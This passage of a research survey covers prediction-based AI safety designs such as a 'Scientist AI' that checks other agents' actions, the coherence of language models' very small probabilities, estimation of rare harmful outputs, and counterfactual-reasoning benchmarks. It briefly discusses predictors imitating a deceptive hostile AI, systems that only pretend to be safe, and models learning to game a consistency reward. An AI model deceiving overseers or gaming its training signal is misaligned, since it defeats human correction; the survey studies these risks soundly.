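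The textbook prompt cannot become vague in this way, because its details keep other AI systems out of the story. A commenter on the post argued that a world matching those details would more probably contain a deceptive AI staging the whole history than 2,000 years of careful human research. Another questioned whether a model trained on a vast amount of text would assign that a higher probability. Jermyn acknowledged that his argument relies heavily on the model's ability to cope with any condition.

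Hubinger and colleagues also consider predicting only the past, when powerful AI was less likely to exist. If developers train a model only on old data, it learns much less. If they include recent data, that data contradicts the events in the prompt, and the model may again treat the prompt as fiction. Users could instead divide a large task into smaller ones, each with a more probable premise, and run them separately. They could not feed one result into the next prompt, since a year's research appearing overnight is even harder to explain. And if each run has an independent chance p of imitating a hostile AI, users should expect about one such imitation in every 1/p runs.

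The researchers' last suggestion is that users could try increasingly improbable prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds danger without adding ability. Even with every precaution, they think the approach stops working for tasks that no conceivable group of people could do. They also leave open whether a model further trained on human feedback still behaves as a predictor at all.

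### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" whose central part estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data and any premise the user supplies. Most texts appear in the data as something a particular source said, which may or may not be true. A user can therefore suppose that a statement is true, instead of supplying a text whose origin the model has to infer. This should make the model less likely to mistake the premise for fiction or a prompt. An improbable premise could still lead the model to infer a hostile AI as the explanation, since that may be the correct inference from the data.

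In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor's training signal depends only on how well its probabilities fit the data, not on what its answers bring about. This removes the predictor's incentive to manipulate, so no one needs to erase anything. To deal with predictions that affect their own outcome, Bengio and colleagues use a subjunctive supposition. The predictor must be able to predict what would happen if the system published a particular answer, without treating that answer as evidence about the past. In the company example, it should predict that publishing 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, and that publishing 10.5 would lead to 10.5. Separate software then looks for an answer that remains correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

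The same predictor acts as a safety check on other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system allows the installation only if the predicted risks are below set limits. The check therefore relies on predictions about actions that may never happen. If it blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done, so people can learn from later data when the check was too permissive, but seldom when it was too strict.

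Bengio and colleagues make limited claims about accuracy. Their ideal answer is defined only if the premise and the data together have a positive probability. They assume that with enough training the predictor comes close to that answer on the questions people tend to ask, but note that it may still be overconfident about rare questions. For consequences that no one has observed, they rely on the assumption that the same causal mechanisms govern the past and the future. They also suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. So far, the paper contains requirements and proofs under stated assumptions, but no finished method for labelling the data.

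### Premises that sometimes come true

Erasing an oracle's answers at random and choosing sites by lottery both replace an improbable premise with an ordinary one whose probability people set in advance. If they set it at one in a thousand, the error bound is d/0.001 instead of d/10⁻⁴⁰. Strange explanations are also less likely to dominate. If a hacker fakes the erasure with probability one in a million, an erasure is still a thousand times more likely to be genuine than faked. Because a random device caused the erasure, it is not evidence of anything else about the world, so the indicative and subjunctive answers agree.

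Nobody can do the same for the textbook prompt. A model has to base its account of 2,000 years without AI on what it has learned about research, politics and human error elsewhere, and no later observation will correct that account. Hudson and Treutlein add that training may then favour hypothetical worlds that are easy to predict over realistic ones.

Hubinger and colleagues examine a compromise in which people actually commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and the prompt states that this number came up. This premise is much less strange than one in which people ignore a powerful predictor for no reason. But the model might still treat tampering with the generator as the likelier explanation, and people in the predicted world would still read the output of other predictors. The researchers conclude that the prompt probably has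 to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. Hudson and Treutlein point out that developers cannot settle a random sample of questions in such a world, so they cannot train a model on the results.

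## Whether language models' very small probabilities make sense

A language model's account of 2,000 years without AI depends on probabilities too small to check by waiting for the events to happen. Researchers can still check whether these probabilities are consistent with each other and whether they rank events sensibly. But "the model's probability" can mean either the probability a model gives to a string of words or the number it writes when asked how likely an event is.

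The first comes directly from training. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a string gives the probability of the whole string, so the ratio rule holds for a prompt and its continuation. The standard formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so apart from rounding, no string is a null event.

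Probabilities that are coherent for strings need not be coherent for events. "The volcano erupted" and "There was an eruption at the volcano" can report the same event, but the rules of probability don't require the two strings to have similar probabilities. Text is also a skewed record of the world, since journalists write about plane crashes and seldom about safe landings. A string's probability also means little by itself. If each word has a probability of one in ten, an ordinary true sentence of twenty words has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one word or phrase.

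### Unlikely sentences and impossible ones

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) took such sentences from earlier experiments on human readers. One begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and can end with "doctor", which is typical, "guest", which is unusual but possible, or "medication" or "stamp", which are impossible because lifeless things can't discover anything. A model passes if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each comparison used 154 pairs of sentences in English and 57 in Mandarin. The researchers tested 35 base models, which are trained only to predict text, without the further training that produces a chat assistant.

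The models usually ranked "doctor" above both impossible endings. They did much worse when the possible word was unrelated to the rest of the sentence and the impossible word was related to it, as with "guest" and "medication". The researchers used only models trained on Mandarin for that comparison, and every model ranked the impossible sentence higher at least half the time. The pattern was the same in both languages.

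The researchers also tested ten sizes of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, but on this one they never rose above chance, and the larger models got slightly worse, if anything.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) obtained more favourable results in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 phrases, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each one four endings. They asked 149 people to sort the completed phrases into categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

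| Category | Example | Answers that matched the category | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Five base models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, ranked the four categories in this order on average. A simpler program that only counts word sequences in a huge text collection did not clearly separate the four categories, which suggests the models had learned more than which words appear together. In another model, OLMo, the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged later in training than the distinctions between the other neighbouring categories.

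The two studies are compatible. A model that gives higher probability to words related to the context will get most comparisons right, because likely events usually involve related words. Michaelov and colleagues chose pairs for which this gives the wrong answer, while Hu and colleagues mainly compared averages over whole categories. The "improbable" events in Hu and colleagues' study were also fairly likely, with an average rating of 45.6 out of 100, so the study doesn't show whether models can tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The human ratings couldn't serve as a standard for that either, since people gave even impossible events about 5.

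Neither study shows how a current chat model would answer a question. Both used base models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither asked a model whether medication can discover a cure. A chat assistant might correctly say no even if its base model still gave the impossible sentence a higher probability. The results matter more for designs that only use a model to continue a text, such as the textbook prompt. Such a model might add a detail because it suits the subject, even though it could not be true in the world the prompt describes.

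### Asking for a number

The numbers that models state need a separate test, because nothing forces a model's answers to separate questions to agree. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a requirement that matters for LawZero's Scientist AI, which can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. If z ranges over the explanations, the law of total probability says that the two methods must agree:

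P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X|z).

In one of Potash's items, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model is given their track records and has to judge whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average is 0.307, which is also the correct answer when the model is asked directly how likely the plant is to close. Potash put each question to the model in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

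Potash compared a model's direct answer with its weighted average and measured the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three ways to separate real conflicts from sensitivity to wording. Averaging several answers will reduce gaps that scatter around zero as the wording changes, but a gap that remains under every wording means the model's judgements conflict.

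| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (not clearly above zero) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (not clearly above zero) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (not clearly above zero) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

(The last column gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.)

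GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's remained after rewording, so asking Gemini again would help less. Longer reasoning did not make a model more coherent.

Every item had a correct answer, so Potash could also compare coherence with accuracy. Depending on the model, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for answers with a gap above 0.5 as for answers with a gap of at most 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because when two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong. The size of the gap doesn't show which one is wrong, and for every model the weighted average was closer to the truth less than half of the time.

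Two of the errors came from confusing indicative and subjunctive suppositions. A table showed how many batteries from two production lines had kept their capacity after fast or slow charging. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery, from either line, was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. The right answer was 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share that kept their capacity among batteries technicians had actually charged slowly. That figure was too high because most of those batteries came from the line that did better with slow charging. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models correctly gave every quantity needed for the right answer when asked for each one separately.

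### Betting against a model

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested language models against many of the laws of probability at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists only if the stated probabilities are incoherent. They asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every event that those ranges can form except the certain one and the impossible one, which left 14 events.

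One model gave two neighbouring ranges for a stock probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 rather than their sum, 0.7833. Someone trading at those probabilities could buy a third of a unit of each separate range, sell a third of a unit of the combined range, and gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less between models, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

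Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. A note that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent increased the guaranteed profit, and the most disruptive notes increased it about tenfold. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit almost disappeared.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect in three models with questions about future events. They checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives added up correctly, whether a broader event was always at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether rewording an event left its probability unchanged. When the questions were in separate chats, most of the tests found violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These models can evidently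 follow the rules when the dialogue includes their earlier answers, but they do not use one fixed set of probabilities across conversations.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their probabilities. They invented eight classes of protein, told models how likely each experimental result was for each class, and compared the models' answers with those from Bayes' rule. Models did badly when they had to answer immediately, but recent models were almost exact when they had time to reason. Reasoning alone failed in a harder version that had no exact formula, and models sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

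A third way to get probabilities from a model is to read them from its internal activity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) trains classifiers on this activity to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. It estimates P(A|B) by applying a classifier to the sentence "Given B, A". The paper counts a belief as stable to the extent that it survives conditioning on the other statements the model does not disbelieve.

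Across 12 models, hardly any pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities, but making them coherent typically took a correction of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones held with similar confidence when a user repeatedly disagreed. The confidence interval for this difference was wholly above zero in only 11 combinations.

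### Why the tests miss rare conditions

All of this evidence concerns fairly ordinary probabilities. Potash kept only items in which the probabilities of the explanations and of the event in question were between 0.1 and 0.9, because near 0 or 1 a model would pass too easily. The reason is visible in the law of total probability. With a single explanation z and its opposite,

P(X) = P(z) × P(X|z) + P(not z) × P(X|not z).

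Suppose z has a probability of one in a million. Then the largest possible error in P(X|z), 0 instead of 1, changes P(X) by one in a million.

| P(z) | Largest change in P(X) | Change in log-odds if P(X) is near one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

The most coherent model in Potash's study had an average gap of 0.08. A mistake about what follows z can produce a gap that large only if z has a probability of at least 2 per cent. A model could therefore give absurd answers about every condition rarer than that and still look as coherent as the best model tested. Mistakes about rare conditions are also hard to see in training loss, for the same reason.

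The result is different if X is rare and hardly ever happens without z. Let z be a massive eruption at Yellowstone next year, and let X be a metre of ash falling on a nearby town. P(X) is then roughly P(z) × P(X|z), so if the model's P(X|z) is ten times higher than its other two answers imply, the gap is about 2.3, far above any average in Potash's table. But Potash also treated every answer below 0.01 as 0.01, which would reduce this gap to zero. That limit didn't affect the study's conclusions about ordinary probabilities, but a study of rare conditions would have to remove it.

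The other tests have similar limits:

- A Dutch book measures absolute differences. Suppose a model gives an eruption, an eruption with missed melt and an eruption without it a probability of one in a million each. Its answers imply that missed melt is certain given an eruption, and so is its absence. Yet the guaranteed profit is only a third of a millionth.
- Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so an event with a probability of one in 730,000 would become 0.0000.
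- Filbry and colleagues raised every probability below one in a million to that figure before scoring it. A model that had ruled out a one-in-a-million hypothesis completely would lose nothing, although no evidence could then revive the hypothesis.
- Dies and colleagues never condition on a statement that the model disbelieves, because their definition of stability excludes such statements.

Better arithmetic will not help if models use small numbers loosely. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to suppose one thing and rate another from 0 to 100, and the answers clustered around a few values. A model that answered similarly might write 0.0001 for anything very unlikely. If it gave that figure both for an eruption and for an eruption with missed melt, its answers would imply that missed melt was certain given an eruption, even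 if it gave a different probability when asked directly.

### What could measure the tail

One remedy is to ask every question on the assumption that the condition holds. Andrews and Sarkar did this with a likely condition when they asked about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, given that the company was still listed. The same method would work for an eruption. However rare eruptions are, it would reveal the error of the forecaster whose probabilities for missed melt and no missed melt, given an eruption, added up to 1.13. It would not show whether the answers are accurate or whether they fit the model's probability for an eruption.

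Checking the fit requires a measure based on ratios. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use one called the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. If the true probability p is one in a million and the estimate is a thousand times too high, the loss is 5.9, while the squared error is about a millionth. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, the loss is 992. This harsher penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where the worst mistake is to overlook a danger. But to use the formula directly, one must know p, and nobody does for a one-off event such as an eruption next year.

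When extremes recur, forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can pass the usual calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. It proposes measuring calibration separately for extremes and penalising failures there during training. This could work for wind speeds, which exceed a high threshold every few years, but a premise that has never come true provides no occurrences to compare with the forecasts.

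### How often a model would do something rare

An easier question is how often a model would produce a particular output. Because this probability is a property of the model rather than the world, anyone can in principle measure it by running the model enough times. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tried to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. They first ran three small language models about four billion times each on each of eight kinds of random input to measure the output probabilities, then picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They tested estimation methods that could each use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the chosen outputs to appear.

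The first method, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for that choice. If an input is sampled a thousand times more often than it would normally occur, each appearance counts for a thousandth. The second method, activation extrapolation, does not require the output to occur. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the output. One version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones.

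Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the output, and it may fail to find them if the behaviour is well hidden, so the researchers remain interested in extrapolation.

Extrapolation depends on assumptions about how a model's features combine. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active together, each with a probability of one in a hundred. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but one in a hundred if they always occur together. As with the operator's machine and sensor, the estimate depends almost entirely on a correlation that ordinary data may not reveal. The center argues that even rough estimates could be useful, because a system that only pretends to be safe would sometimes misjudge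 when to act, and so cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless system does by accident.

Extrapolation has since beaten sampling by a wide margin in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers, their estimates of the average output were in some cases over 100 times better than sampling with the same amount of computation. For rare events, the advantage grew as the events became rarer. However, these were basic networks with random weights and inputs, and a trained language model has far more structure.

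*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from the probability that a language model answers a given question harmfully. If that probability is above some limit for one question in 10,000, then 10,000 new questions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such question. The paper uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to forecast the worst case among future questions. The calculation assumes that these resemble the questions in the sample, which may not hold when people deliberately choose questions to break a model's safeguards.

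*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare output into a series of steps, each moderately likely given the one before. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give an event with a probability of one in a billion. The product form of the ratio rule gives the rare output's probability without requiring an estimate under a condition that is rare given the previous step. If the sampling reaches the last step, it also produces examples of the rare output, so researchers could study what else the model tends to write with it. For a model that writes news reports, they could collect its rare reports of an eruption at Yellowstone and count how many mention missed melt. That would show the model's conditional prediction about the text, but a geologist would still have to judge whether it was a good prediction about the volcano.

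## What language models do when asked to suppose something very unlikely

Sampling a model repeatedly can show what it writes on the rare occasions when it reports an eruption. Most users would instead state the premise and ask what follows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but keep its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

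A model that answers "France" has reverted to real-world facts, a failure known as premise drift. A model can also change more than the premise requires. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, but a model that repeats the country in the premise will say "Canada". With longer questions, a model may keep to the premise but skip the steps between it and its consequences. Asked what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, it might predict a different election result without explaining how the lack of smartphones led to it.

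How much a model should change its answers also depends on whether the supposition is indicative or subjunctive. Most experiments use premises that everyone knows are false, such as Paris being in Italy, and people naturally read these as subjunctive.

### A test with 220 open questions

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, looked for these failures in long, free-form answers. Their test, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions, of which 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. They selected the questions from 611 candidates on websites such as xkcd's *What If*, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and AlternateHistory. One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War.

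Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers scored the explanations. They used another language model, GPT-5.4, to break each answer into claims and the links between them. The first score is the share of causal links that the answer itself clearly supports. For the second, GPT-5.4 graded the answer against requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the two.

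The best of the six models scored 64.6. The researchers also classified the faults in weak answers (those that scored below 60). One answer could have several faults.

| Model | Final score | Premise drift | Causal gap | Broken chain | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
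| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% | 48.1% |

Causal gaps, meaning unsupported links or missing steps between cause and effect, were the most common fault in every model's weak answers. This is partly a result of the method, because half of the score that defines a weak answer goes down when links are unsupported. The rates cover only weak answers, so premise drift is probably less common across all the models' answers.

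The researchers had people check the automatic scoring. In three audits, people accepted at least 98.7 per cent of the claims GPT-5.4 had extracted and between 88.7 and 92.3 per cent of the links. The final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human scorers.

When Claude Sonnet 5 rescored all the answers, the ranking stayed the same and the final scores changed by only 0.6 points on average. This check matters because the original judge and the winner were both GPT models, which could have biased the scores. The scores are also hard to inflate. An answer that merely restated the question earned about 6 points, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than one point.

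### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues stress that the score measures an explanation's coherence, not its truth. A detailed, well-connected account of something that would never have happened can score highly. A correct answer that leaves out an obvious step loses credit, because the judge's instructions forbid it to fill gaps from its own knowledge.

The requirements are demanding, as the answer about female pilots shows. The model predicted a modest military benefit, no change in who won the war, and a larger effect on the place of women in the armed forces. GPT-5.4 graded the answer 5 out of 10 overall. It gave only 3 for the first requirement, because the answer did not describe an earlier change in American history that would have made the policy possible. But the model had been told to suppose that there were such pilots, and a subjunctive supposition can begin with a local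 miracle. The answer also lost credit for not comparing the Americans with Soviet women pilots. Some of the lost points therefore reflect a lack of thoroughness more than a failure to reason from the premise.

WhatIfBench also has no matching questions about real events, so we can't tell how much the unreal premises contribute to the low scores. A model might leave just as many gaps when explaining the actual consequences of the smartphone. The six models rank in almost the same order as they do on a general index of AI ability (rank correlation 0.94), as one would expect if WhatIfBench mainly measured skill at writing long causal explanations.

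### Real documents and their invented twins

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) provide such a control in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing the names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version consistent. For example, if a document reported 14 casualties, with 9 people injured and 5 killed, the new numbers also had to add up. A model could answer the questions about the real and fictitious versions by the same steps, but its memory would help only with the real one.

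All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, with overall accuracy falling by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. The largest fall on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent, which means it made 1.8 times as many errors.

The models rarely fell back on the remembered fact. When they got a reasoning question about a fictitious document wrong, they gave the real document's answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time. Familiar names evidently help in some less direct way, which the researchers have not identified. More reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest.

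An invented name is unfamiliar but not improbable, so a variation on the experiment comes closer to supposing something false. The researchers replaced only some of the details, so that a document mixed real names with false statements about them. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. The models therefore handled a wholly invented world better than the real world with some facts changed, which is what most what-if questions describe.

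### A small effect and a biased judge

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took facts about Czech and Slovak life, stored as simple data entries, and made false versions by swapping in other people, places or dates. They then asked nine models with downloadable weights to write the entries as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

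The main judge, a language model called Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to the data from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct it made almost no difference.

A few outputs drifted from the premise to real-world facts. When the data put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born.

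The researchers could have reached a different conclusion with another judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same texts and found a difference of 0.18, more than three times as large as the one Kimi K3 found. The researchers scored some of the texts themselves to find out which judge to trust. On 108 texts that they had not used to tune the judge's instructions, Kimi K3 matched the human score exactly 71 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek 48 per cent.

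Kimi K3 was also biased. It gave all the texts higher scores than the human scorers did, especially those based on true data, and this bias was several times larger than the 0.05 effect found using its scores. The remaining effect may therefore come from the judge. A judge can agree well with people on average and still favour one side of a comparison, so good overall agreement, such as Wang and colleagues report, does not rule out this kind of bias.

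The experiment may also understate the conflict, because the models often lacked the facts, such as the date of a battle, and so could not revert to them. When asked to classify the data as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing.

### Deducing from something false

The effects are much larger when a model has to draw conclusions from a false premise. For example, if all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, then all felines are Siamese, which is absurd. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (first titled *If Pigs Could Fly*), Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models logical problems from six collections and told them to reason only from the stated premises. Average accuracy was 72 per cent when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted.

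The gap did not widen with longer chains of reasoning, but it did depend on the form of the argument. It was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" and about 32 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". People similarly tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, models had to combine a premise with facts they had learned. For example, the researchers told a model to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. When the premise agreed with what the models had learned, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When the premise contradicted it, their accuracy fell almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

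Some of these errors are open to dispute. A reader who supposes that rain makes deserts spread has to decide what else would be different, and might reasonably doubt that the rain would be good for cacti. As with imaging, the answer depends on which world counts as closest, and the question does not specify that.

### Why the results differ

The experiments set different tasks, and each task requires the model to do something different with its own knowledge.

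| Task | What the model must do with its own knowledge | Cost of an unreal premise |
|---|---|---|
| Put false data into sentences | Keep it out | 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Answer questions about a document with invented details | Keep it out | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Keep it out, even if the conclusion is absurd | 14 points |
| Combine a false premise with remembered facts | Use some of it and set aside the rest | From at least 90 per cent to near chance |
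| Describe an altered world | Decide how much of it would still be true | Unknown, because there is no control |

A model only has to copy a false date to use it in a sentence. In a deduction, the premises still contain everything the model needs, but the answer they imply conflicts with what it knows. Forecasting is harder because the model needs its knowledge of the real world to make any prediction. To describe a world without smartphones, it must work out, without being told, which facts depend on smartphones.

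The studies also used models of different ages, which could account for some of the differences. Joishy and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, while most of the models in the data-to-text study were newer. But three of the studies tested the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their results suggest that the task matters too. The model lost only 1.4 points overall on fictitious documents. In Yamin and colleagues' test, however, it showed much the same pattern as GPT-4o, and Joishy and colleagues found a clear gap for it, as they did for all their models.

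A model's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another. The textbook prompt in the earlier section on AI designs requires a forecast that covers 2,000 years, which is much harder than copying a false date or making a valid deduction about felines.

### What newer models have overtaken

Concern about these failures goes back at least to 2023, when Zhaofeng Wu and others first released *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Joishy and colleagues cite that study as evidence that models do worse when information contradicts their training data. Some of the early results no longer hold. CounterBench, a test introduced in 2025, consists of formal counterfactual questions about a stated set of causes and effects. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Think Thrice* that models at first did little better than chance on it. The six models that took WhatIfBench scored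 between 77 and 86 per cent.

Those six also scored between 90 and 93 per cent on IfQA, a set of short factual questions with a counterfactual premise. The ranking changed from test to test. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and fifth on WhatIfBench. Progress on short questions with definite answers has evidently not carried over in full to long explanations. (Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those in Potash's study of coherence, may do better on both.)

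*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) found a large difference between models on a related task. Four models had to say what happened in 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events. Some of the findings contradict what most people would expect. For instance, when daycare centres in one study introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, lateness increased. The findings are real, so the models didn't have to suppose anything, but to answer correctly they sometimes had to accept a result that seems unlikely.

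On surprising cases where the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, GPT-4.1 was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 65 per cent of the time, less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 74 per cent. GPT-5.2 was right 95 per cent of the time, so at least one model had largely overcome the difficulty.

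He argues that intuition misleads the models, but the evidence for this is mixed. Across all the models and prompts, accuracy on this type of question was 69 per cent for surprising findings and 68 per cent for obvious ones. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 27 points on obvious findings but by only 14 on surprising ones. However, only eight surprising cases were of this type, and the three people who classified the cases by how intuitive they were agreed only moderately. A few unusual cases could explain much of the difference in benefit.

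### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to have the model identify the conflict with reality before it reasons from the premises. Joishy and colleagues first asked models whether a statement was true in reality, then asked them to reason from the premises. This cut the gap between familiar and conflicting problems from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Making both requests in a single prompt did not help.

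Prompts helped less with open questions. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with two prompts designed for causal or counterfactual reasoning, and its final score rose by 2.6 points with one and 1.4 with the other. The more successful prompt made the answers more complete but hardly changed the share of causal links they supported.

Lin and colleagues use a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers a question, changes one of its assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, which the researchers call double counterfactual consistency. If they don't, the model starts again. On average, the answers matched after about four attempts.

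The researchers tested this on six small open models. It improved results on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant details. On the problems with irrelevant details, however, the Qwen models improved only when the prompt left out worked examples. On counterfactual questions about computer code, it improved the Llama models' results and worsened the others'.

Agreement is also an imperfect sign of good reasoning. A model that ignored the changed assumption would pass by giving the same answer every time. When the researchers used agreement as a reward in training, they had to stop early to keep models from learning to just repeat their first answer. No method can help when the premise is a contradiction, as in Lin and colleagues' own example of a counterfactual question, which asks whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were prime.

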